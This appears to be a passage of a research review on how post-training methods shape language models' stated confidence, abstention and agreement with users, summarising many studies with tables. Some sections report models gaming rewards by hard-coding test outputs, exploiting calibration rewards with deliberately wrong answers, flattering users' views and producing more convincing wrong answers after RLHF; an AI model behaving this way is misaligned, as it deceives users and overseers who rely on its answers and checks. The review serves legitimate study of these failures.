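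Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that RLVR cannot fix this kind of confidence, because the model never produces a less certain answer token for training to reinforce. Even if it did, a correctness reward would still push a moderate probability towards 1.

Their training results fit this account. GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 80.5% to 83.8%, and this gain explains the fall in its ECE from 0.168 to 0.148. SFT on the correct labels gave a much lower ECE, 0.060, with 81.3% accuracy. But the SFT models learned to answer without reasoning first, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from the effect of reasoning. The Qwen3 models had also already been through post-training, so the experiment shows that more RLVR leaves the certainty of answer tokens in place, but not which earlier stage produced it.

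Probabilities close to 1 can still rank answers, as they did in the HotpotQA experiment, because a token with a probability of 0.9999 ranks above one with 0.995.

### Reasoning models against instruction-tuned models

The evidence that reasoning helps calibration comes mainly from finished models. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They asked each model to solve a question, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Across six sets of 1,000 questions, they report that the reasoning model did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

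The table shows results for two of the families on the two sets of factual questions.

| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.8%, 0.129, 0.769 | 51.7%, 0.297, 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.7%, 0.042, 0.782 | 49.1%, 0.195, 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview | 73.8%, 0.052, 0.795 | 47.0%, 0.219, 0.759 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4%, 0.084, 0.675 | 64.0%, 0.246, 0.643 |
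| GLM-Z1, the GLM reasoning model | 82.4%, 0.029, 0.777 | 57.0%, 0.209, 0.721 |

GLM-Z1's accuracy on NonambigQA was seven points lower than GLM-4's, yet it was better calibrated, so higher accuracy cannot explain its better calibration. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave more than 80% of its answers one of the top two confidence levels. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used a wider range of levels, though its confidence was rarely below 55%.

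The published count of 33 is slightly too high because it misses an exception. On the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.105 against 0.094). More seriously, the main results for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking switched on are identical to three decimal places on all six question sets. These are different models, so one set of results is almost certainly a copying error. Without the duplicated rows, the reasoning models win 26 of 30 comparisons, so the overall finding still holds.

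The duplication matters more for Qwen3, because the paper uses that model to test the effect of reasoning itself. Qwen3 can answer with or without extended thinking, so comparing the two modes holds the weights constant. The paper also reports separate Qwen3 figures from experiments that asked for confidence in a different form. When the model stated its confidence in words alone, thinking lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA, and raised AUROC by about 0.11 on both. Even leaving out the doubtful figures, then, thinking improved this model's calibration. Both modes come from the same training, so the comparison does not show whether that training helped or harmed calibration.

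### Doubts in the reasoning text

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to "slow thinking", in which a model considers alternatives, checks its answer and backtracks. When asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B considered Solon, settled on Cleisthenes, then considered and rejected Pericles. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning at different points and asked for an answer, the answer stayed the same but the stated confidence rose and fell.

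They repeated this measurement for several models, stopping the reasoning after each tenth of its length. Calibration improved steadily over the course of the reasoning in the reasoning models, but showed no consistent trend or worsened in the instruction-tuned models.

To find out which parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning mattered, the researchers edited it and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. GPT-4.1 made the edits that required rewriting. In one version, it removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it kept only the steps that supported the final answer and cut the alternatives and reversals.

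| Reasoning the model saw | TriviaQA: ECE, AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042, 0.782 | 0.195, 0.749 |
| Without the passage assessing its confidence | 0.063, 0.763 | 0.187, 0.718 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.109, 0.837 | 0.262, 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and reversals | 0.161, 0.734 | 0.341, 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150, 0.689 | 0.359, 0.618 |

Accuracy changed little between the edited versions. Removing the alternatives worsened ECE about as much as removing all the reasoning, while removing the explicit assessment of confidence had only a small effect. Removing expressions of doubt made the model overconfident but raised its AUROC. On TriviaQA, it gave almost all its answers a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were usually right.

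This experiment and the one in which Yaldiz and colleagues swapped the reasoning both suggest that what a model writes at the end depends heavily on the text before it. The answer token repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, but the stated confidence can also reflect the doubts and rejected alternatives in it. If the reasoning contains none, the model has much less reason to state a lower confidence. The edits also shortened the text and left the model with reasoning it had not written, so some of the effect may have other causes.

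Slow thinking also improved calibration in instruction-tuned models. Yoon and colleagues gave three such models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning and asked them to reason in the same way. ECE fell for all three models on both factual sets, and AUROC rose. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4 and from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5. The models received no additional training, so this improvement does not require RLVR. But forcing reasoning models to continue by appending "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration further.

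### Separating distillation from RLVR

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the models with the clearest improvement, was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had no RLVR of its own. OR1-Preview was trained from it with RLVR, so comparing these two models better isolates the effect of RLVR. On the factual questions in the table above, RLVR slightly worsened ECE and slightly improved AUROC. Almost all of OR1-Preview's advantage over Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was already present after distillation.

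In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared the same three models on harder questions. The next table gives each model's accuracy and the ECE and AUROC of its stated confidence. It lists OR1-Preview under its full name, Skywork-OR1.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.7%, 0.752, 0.695 | 65.7%, 0.240, 0.813 | 51.3%, 0.183, 0.928 |
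| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | 39.4%, 0.411, 0.603 | 62.6%, 0.217, 0.798 | 63.6%, 0.174, 0.790 |
| SuperGPQA, many disciplines | 31.2%, 0.446, 0.644 | 48.1%, 0.352, 0.659 | 50.4%, 0.298, 0.665 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 5.3%, 0.623, 0.615 | 7.3%, 0.702, 0.611 | 6.8%, 0.624, 0.615 |

Zeng and colleagues report that calibration on reasoning tasks improves after distillation and again after RLVR. Much of the improvement after distillation comes from higher accuracy. On the AIME, accuracy plus ECE is 85% for the instruction-tuned model and 90% for the distilled one, so the distilled model was probably more confident, and its ECE fell because it solved far more problems. The rise in AUROC is a separate improvement.

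In the second step, Skywork-OR1 got fewer AIME problems right than the distilled model it started from, but its ECE was lower and its AUROC higher. Its implied average confidence fell from about 90% to 70%. There were only 60 AIME problems, each attempted five times, but implied confidence also fell by about three points on both GPQA and SuperGPQA. This is the opposite of what happened in the HotpotQA experiment.

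A smaller pair of models showed neither effect. DeepCoder-14B adds RLVR on programming problems to the 14-billion-parameter distilled model. Its ECE was lower than the distilled model's on all six of the study's question sets. Its implied average confidence stayed within two points of the distilled model's, so higher accuracy explains most of the improvement on reasoning tasks. So RLVR does not always make an already distilled model more overconfident, and in one case it made the model less overconfident.

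On SimpleQA, distillation made ECE worse, although Yoon and colleagues had found the same distilled model better calibrated on other factual questions. There are two likely reasons. First, the distilled model rarely stated low confidence, which increases ECE when only 7% of answers are right. Second, Zeng and colleagues measured calibration only on the questions each model attempted. Across SimpleQA and a second factual set, FreshQA, the instruction-tuned model declined 2,492 questions and the distilled model only 76, so their ECE values cover different questions. If the instruction-tuned model tended to decline the questions it found hardest, leaving them out made its calibration look better.

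### What separates the two findings

The findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Damani and colleagues measured the same model before and after RLVR. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with related instruction-tuned models, which may owe some of their overconfidence to preference training. RLVR could raise a model's confidence and still leave it better calibrated than a related instruction-tuned model. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the base model in the HotpotQA experiment already had an implied average confidence of 93%, about as high as that of many instruction-tuned models.

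The form in which a model states its confidence matters at least as much. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability instead of one of ten labelled levels, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's ECE on NonambigQA rose from 0.195 to 0.380. That increase is three times as large as the one RLVR caused on other tasks in the HotpotQA experiment. The reasoning models lost most of their advantage in ECE on this question set. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was level with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.374), and GLM-Z1 was worse than GLM-4 (0.306 against 0.217). The reasoning models still had higher AUROC. Damani and colleagues used bare numbers throughout, the format in which reasoning models do worst.

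The models also differed greatly in how much they reasoned. After RLVR on HotpotQA, the model wrote an average of 92 tokens per question, about a short paragraph, and 142 on other tasks. In the Jerlov Award example, it restated the question, described the award and named a winner without considering anyone else. The prompt that restored its calibration on other tasks told it to look for ways its reasoning could be wrong, and also made it write more. The models in the comparison by Yoon and colleagues wrote much longer reasoning with frequent reversals, and their calibration worsened when the reversals were removed.

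The most plausible reading is that a correctness reward does not directly teach a model to state its confidence accurately, but may help if it also leads the model to explore alternatives in writing. When a task rewards a quick answer, the model doesn't get this benefit and its confidence drifts towards 100%. None of these studies tested this properly, which would require training one base model with RLVR on tasks that call for short and long reasoning, then asking for its confidence in the same way each time. A more direct remedy for overconfidence is to include the stated confidence in the reward.

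### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared training methods in a more controlled way. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first was trained with SFT on correct solutions from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the second with RLVR using GRPO, and the third with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own reasoning and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token.

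They measured how concentrated the model's probabilities are at each token by averaging −log p over the k most likely next tokens. A higher score means greater confidence. With k = 2, probabilities of 50% and 50% give 0.69, while 99% and 1% give 2.31, because −log p is large for the unlikely token.

The first test measured whether the score just before the model began to reason was higher for problems it went on to solve. A problem counted as solved if the most common answer among many samples was right. The second test averaged the score over each complete chain of thought and compared a majority vote among all samples with a vote among the most confident 10%. The results are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

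| Training after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the RLVR model was usually more confident about problems it would fail than about problems it would solve (AUROC 0.320). After reasoning, it was the only trained model whose confidence helped to pick out correct solutions. About half of its average gain came from the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, but it also gained 3.5 points on the 500 problems of MATH500.

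Early in the reasoning, the RLVR model's confidence scores were almost the same for solutions that turned out right and those that turned out wrong, but they separated quickly once the model had committed to an approach. Averaging the scores over only the last 40% of the reasoning raised accuracy slightly further, to 63.3%. In the model trained by on-policy distillation, the relationship reversed during reasoning, and wrong solutions ended up with higher confidence than right ones.

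The token probabilities of the reasoning therefore still contained useful information about correctness after RLVR, in a model of the same size as the one that stated near-certainty on HotpotQA. Li and colleagues did not ask their models to state confidence, and the score they used is not a probability, so it has no ECE. The score can rank several solutions to the same problem, but a user who sees only one solution cannot work out from it how likely that solution is to be right.

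## Guessing, abstaining and pleasing the rater

A user who sees a single answer and cannot tell how likely it is to be right may be better off if the model abstains (declines to give a definite answer). How often a model abstains depends partly on how training scores "I don't know". A correctness reward usually gives it zero, the same as a wrong answer. Under a preference reward, its score depends on what raters think of it.

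### The value of a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever the model has any chance of being right. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

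Such errors begin in pretraining, because birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but most benchmarks use the exam's scoring, so a developer who optimises for them has little reason to teach this.

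GRPO turns this incentive into updates. If half of a model's answers to a question are abstentions and the other half are guesses with a 5% chance of success, the average reward is 0.025. An abstention then scores 0.025 below average, and a guess scores, on average, 0.025 above. Training therefore slowly shifts probability from abstaining to guessing. A question with no right answer produces no update, so any loss of abstention on unanswerable questions must come from training on answerable ones.

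A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The table gives the average score for three levels of p.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | p = 5% | p = 60% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
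| 0 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.90 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.80 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.50 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. They argue that a few extra tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place everywhere else.

### What AbstentionBench measured

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg. Others rest on a false premise, concern something nobody knows, or depend on personal opinion. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

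A language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, classified each response as an abstention or not. Its labels matched human labels for 88% of a sample of responses from two chat models. Its prompt also indicated whether the question called for abstention, which could have influenced its labels.

The best-known result is that reasoning fine-tuning reduced abstention by 24% on average. It comes from two pairs of models.

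| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1-32B | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 points in the first pair and 28 in the second, so the 24% is a fall in percentage points. The relative fall was about a third. Both models are distilled reasoning models, so this result does not measure the effect of RLVR. The test procedure may also have contributed, because the researchers appended the words "Final Answer:" after s1.1's reasoning, which encourages a definite answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, only slightly below the chat model GPT-4o's 69%.

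The reasoning models often wrote down their doubts and then answered anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Yoon and colleagues had found that doubts in the reasoning text lower the confidence a model states afterwards, but evidently these doubts do not reliably stop it from answering.

The benchmark's results for Tülu 3 come closer to separating preference training from RLVR, because the researchers tested the model after each stage.

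| Stage | 8 billion parameters: accuracy, recall | 70 billion parameters: accuracy, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 42%, 44% | 50%, 49% |
| SFT | 65%, 43% | 70%, 57% |
| DPO | 74%, 53% | 79%, 67% |
| RLVR | 75%, 51% | 79%, 66% |

DPO raised recall by ten points at both sizes, and RLVR lowered it by one or two. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that optimising for a clear-cut reward also affects how models respond to questions that have no clear answer. The drop fits the incentive to guess, but one or two points is a small change when the judge is wrong 12% of the time, and the RLVR stage used only about 30,000 prompts. The much larger gain from DPO may partly reflect the preference labels, which took honesty and truthfulness into account. Tülu's post-training data also included examples from CoCoNot, which supplies several of the benchmark's test sets, so some of the improvement after SFT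 and DPO may come from training on similar questions.

More recent models show a similar weakness. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of six models on questions from AbstentionBench and mathematics problems with a missing number. The instruction-tuned versions did better at abstaining than at answering, and the reasoning versions did worse. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning fine-tuning. But the pairs include a distilled model, and some of the instruction-tuned versions were also trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLVR.

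In the same study, 83 people judged whether a selection of these questions could be answered. They were more accurate than any of the reasoning models were at abstaining, and they spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models usually mentioned the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning but then continued, so they had less trouble noticing the gap than acting on it.

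### Giving credit for abstention

The simplest change to the reward is to score an abstention above a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In the formula above, this penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

GRPO applies this threshold by comparing answers within a group. The table gives the advantages for two groups of eight answers, first with a right-or-wrong reward and then with TruthRL's reward.

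| Answers in the group | Reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 3 abstained, 4 wrong | Right or wrong | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 right, 3 abstained, 4 wrong | TruthRL | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| 4 right, 3 abstained, 1 wrong | Right or wrong | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 right, 3 abstained, 1 wrong | TruthRL | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |

TruthRL's reward makes abstentions more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones and less likely when right answers outnumber wrong ones. The right-or-wrong reward makes them less likely in both cases.

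Wei and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the same instruction-tuned models. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of factual questions that it had to answer from memory. The last column is the remainder.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
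| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, as expected from its incentive. Accuracy rose by almost five points, but wrong answers rose by ten. SFT on correct answers also eliminated abstention, because its examples always contain an answer. TruthRL gave about six fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the right-or-wrong reward.

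RLHF preserved abstention but reduced accuracy. In the same test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it barely changed abstention or accuracy. The effect of a preference reward depends on which answers the reward model scores highly, so these results may not apply to other reward models. All these models had already been post-trained, so the comparison measures the effect of further post-training.

A model that abstains more will make fewer errors even if it chooses what to decline at random. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared TruthRL with a filter that withholds the starting model's least confident answers, set so that both answered the same share of questions. The starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, and on 84.6% of those withheld by a filter based on how far repeated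 samples agreed in meaning. TruthRL was therefore no better than the filter at choosing which questions to decline. It still made fewer errors on the questions it answered, mainly because training had improved its answers.

They then trained the same models on a plain right-or-wrong reward and afterwards added a filter that used a probe of the model's activations. This combination had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. A system can therefore abstain well even if RLVR has taught its model always to answer, provided that something outside the model decides whether to give the answer.

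Changing TruthRL's reward for abstention was a poor way to control how often the model answered. An abstention reward of a should make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. Rewards of +0.5, 0 and −0.5 give thresholds of 75%, 50% and 25%, so models trained with them should answer very different shares of the questions. But in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share answered varied by less than five percentage points. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, answered 23% of questions when trained with the highest abstention reward and 19% with the lowest.

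GRPO may be part of the cause. Once a model abstains in every sample for a question, all the samples get the same reward, so training on that question cannot bring the answers back. Zhang and colleagues cite work that also traces the problem to vanishing updates.

### Training on unanswerable questions

TruthRL's reward concerns questions that have an answer which the model may not know. A question with missing information calls for a different skill, because no amount of knowledge would make it answerable. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to recognise such questions, first with SFT and then with GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Leaving aside a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

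| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | none exists | 0 | 0.3, or 1 with a correct account of what is missing |

On an answerable question, this reward discourages abstention more strongly than ordinary RLVR does. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" loses a full point. The reward therefore trains the model to detect faulty questions but gives it no incentive to abstain when it can't answer a valid one.

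| Version | Right, answerable questions | Abstained, answerable questions | Abstained, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| After SFT only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| No penalty for abstaining on answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |

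Without unanswerable questions in training, the model almost stopped abstaining on either kind of question, and got more of the answerable ones right. Without the penalty, it declined more than a third of the questions it should have tried to answer. SFT accounted for most of the improvement on unanswerable questions, and RLVR added another 16 points. The test questions came largely from the same collections as the SFT data, and on two outside test sets the gains over the starting model were only nine or ten points.

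Tsvilodub and colleagues likewise found that RLVR can improve abstention if the training data include unanswerable questions. They used GRPO to train four reasoning models on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. Simply rewarding the right response, whether an answer or an abstention, was enough to improve abstention, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by only two points.

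They also tested a reward for reasoning that stops soon after it identifies the missing information. For a chain of thought with n sentences that first mentions the gap in sentence k, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

If a model identifies the missing information in sentence 10, abstains correctly and stops after sentence 20, it earns a reward of 0.75. Continuing to sentence 40 lowers the reward to 0.625. On unanswerable questions, this reward shortened the average chain of thought from 1,261 tokens to 591. A simple length penalty shortened it to 243 tokens but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by nine points, compared with three for this reward. The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, and the prompt included a warning that information might be missing, so abstention may improve less in ordinary use.

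### Agreeing with the user

A correctness reward encourages guessing, while a preference reward can encourage a model to give answers that please the rater. When raters can't easily check an answer, they have to judge it by qualities other than correctness. One result is that reward models are biased against answers that admit doubt, which *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces to the raters. Another is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with views the user has stated.

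In the standard early study, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in RLHF-trained assistants from several developers. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) summarises the study as showing that human raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one that contradicted the user. It also describes a 2026 analysis by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia of how training amplifies this bias. Whether agreement rises or falls depends, to a first approximation, on whether answers that endorse the user's belief get a higher average reward than answers that do not.

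A small bias in the reward model can have a large effect when the KL penalty is weak. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's mistaken view 30% of the time, and the reward model scores those answers 0.2 higher than the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means raters prefer the agreeing answer only 55% of the time. The optimal policy endorses the mistaken view 34% of the time when the KL coefficient β is 1, and 76% of the time when β is 0.1.

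A correctness reward gives no credit for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, so RLVR has no built-in bias towards agreement. But its usual training questions rarely include a user's opinion, so the model gets little practice in resisting one. Questions of value have no answer key, so a correctness reward cannot correct the model on them.

Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that sycophancy can be invisible in a model's overall distribution of opinions. If 60% of users hold one view and 40% hold the other, a model that agrees with each of them produces a 60/40 split, yet no user hears the opposing view from it. In a small test on disputed questions of value, they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow the user's view and seldom gave principled reasons when they changed position. Because both are finished models, the test cannot show which stage of training was responsible.

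### Convincing the rater

An answer can also mislead a rater without flattering anyone's opinion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge answers that a model produced before and after RLHF. Training made the answers more convincing without making them more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming tasks.

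*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) follows this effect through the stages of training, testing whether a model's explanation helps a reader notice that its answer is wrong. Three language models acted as readers and judged each answer first without its explanation and then with it. "Hidden" errors are wrong answers that the readers initially accepted, and "visible" errors are those they initially rejected. The table gives the share of each group that they rejected after seeing the explanation, for Tülu 3.1 8B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

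| Stage | Accuracy | Hidden errors rejected | Visible errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32% | 70% | 90% |
| SFT | 66% | 72% | 87% |
| DPO | 82% | 60% | 82% |
| Final model | 88% | 66% | 83% |

After DPO, the readers caught fewer errors of both kinds. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all explanations more fluent and so removes cues that something is wrong. The last model recovered half of the loss on hidden errors. Zhu and colleagues call it only "Instruct", but in the Tülu recipe the stage after DPO is RLVR.

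The rejection rate for visible errors fell between SFT and DPO in all eight combinations of two model families and four benchmarks. The results for hidden errors were mixed, and in the other family, OLMo 2, the rate on GSM8K fell again in the final stage. Persuasive writing could explain the declines, but so could the rise in accuracy from 66% to 82% between SFT and DPO, because the mistakes that disappeared may have been the easiest to spot.

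The readers in this experiment were models, but Zhu and colleagues compared the models' judgements with those of 19 students on 40 mathematics answers and found moderate agreement. The students judged 84% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 81% with one. Explanations may therefore add little for readers who can check an answer themselves.

Making explanations sound less certain did not solve the problem. When Zhu and colleagues rewrote the least confident ones to express doubt, the readers did little better than when every explanation was hedged. Pointing out where each mathematics solution conflicted with alternative solutions worked better. For factual questions, the readers needed notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim.

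### Passing a flawed check

RLVR carries a similar risk whenever the check doesn't fully test the task. If a program's tests cover only a few inputs, a model can earn full reward by hard-coding the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. Because this works every time, training can reinforce it until the model does it routinely. High training accuracy is then no evidence that the model can do the task.

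A check is also harder to distinguish from a rater when a language model does the checking, since a persuasive answer may pass. In work on abstention, Liang and colleagues guarded against this by using a strict verifier to score the model's accounts of missing information during training, and a different, stronger model to evaluate them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also used separate judges for training and testing, so that a model that had learned to exploit the training judge would not automatically satisfy the test judge.

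## Rewards that score the stated confidence

A filter can withhold doubtful answers, but users still need to know how far to trust the answers they receive. The usual RLVR reward does not encourage a model to tell them. The near-certainty that sometimes follows RLVR could come from checkable rewards in general, or only from rewarding nothing but correctness. Damani and colleagues tested this by keeping the checker and adding a second term to the reward that scores the model's stated confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

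### Correctness minus squared error

For an answer with stated confidence c, the RLCR reward is

y − (c − y)²

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the second term is the Brier score of a single answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is

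p × (1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The squared term on the right is zero only when c equals p, so the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model states its true chance of being right. For p = 0.7, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, and stating 100% gives 0.40. Because p² rises with p, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state how likely that is. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has no calibration error, but its reward is 0, which is less than the p² available from any answer with some chance of being right.

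Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. Suppose the reward uses the logarithmic score instead, adding ln c to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The table shows the average reward when the model states the true chance that its answer is right.

| Chance of being right | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
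| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | +0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | +0.57 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, an answer that is certainly wrong receives a higher reward than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues derive a general condition for avoiding this: at every confidence level, the bonus for correctness must be at least as large as the scoring penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. With squared error, this difference is 1 − 2c, where c is the stated confidence, and it never exceeds 1. With the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero, so no finite bonus is large enough.

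The team produced this failure in a small test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict which of five options would be drawn next, after showing it up to five random draws. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was always wrong, with 0% confidence. Under the logarithmic score, the model gave that answer almost every time, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero. Under squared error, it made real predictions, with 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, where the prompt didn't suggest an answer that was sure to be wrong, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't fail this way. It reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for squared error.

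A model rewarded only for calibration can also score well by answering wrongly and stating low confidence. When the researchers continued training their RLVR model on the squared-error term alone, it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Applying that reward only to the tokens that discuss and state the confidence kept accuracy at 62.0%, but AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance.

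### RLCR in and out of domain

In the main experiments, RLCR and plain RLVR used the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the same questions and checker. For RLCR, the researchers also asked the model to write a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. For another comparison, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

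| Training | Trained task: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR plus separate classifier | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |
| Mathematics, RLVR | 72.9%, 0.26, 0.47 | 52.5%, 0.49, 0.52 |
| Mathematics, RLVR plus separate classifier | 72.9%, 0.10, 0.78 | 52.5%, 0.33, 0.55 |
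| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7%, 0.10, 0.67 | 50.9%, 0.25, 0.60 |

The near-certainty disappeared even though the checker stayed the same, so a checkable reward does not by itself make a model overconfident. The written analysis explains only a small part of the change. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA when it skipped the analysis, while prompting the RLVR model to write one only lowered its ECE to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model wrote 113 tokens per question, about as many as the RLVR model, so good calibration did not require long reasoning here.

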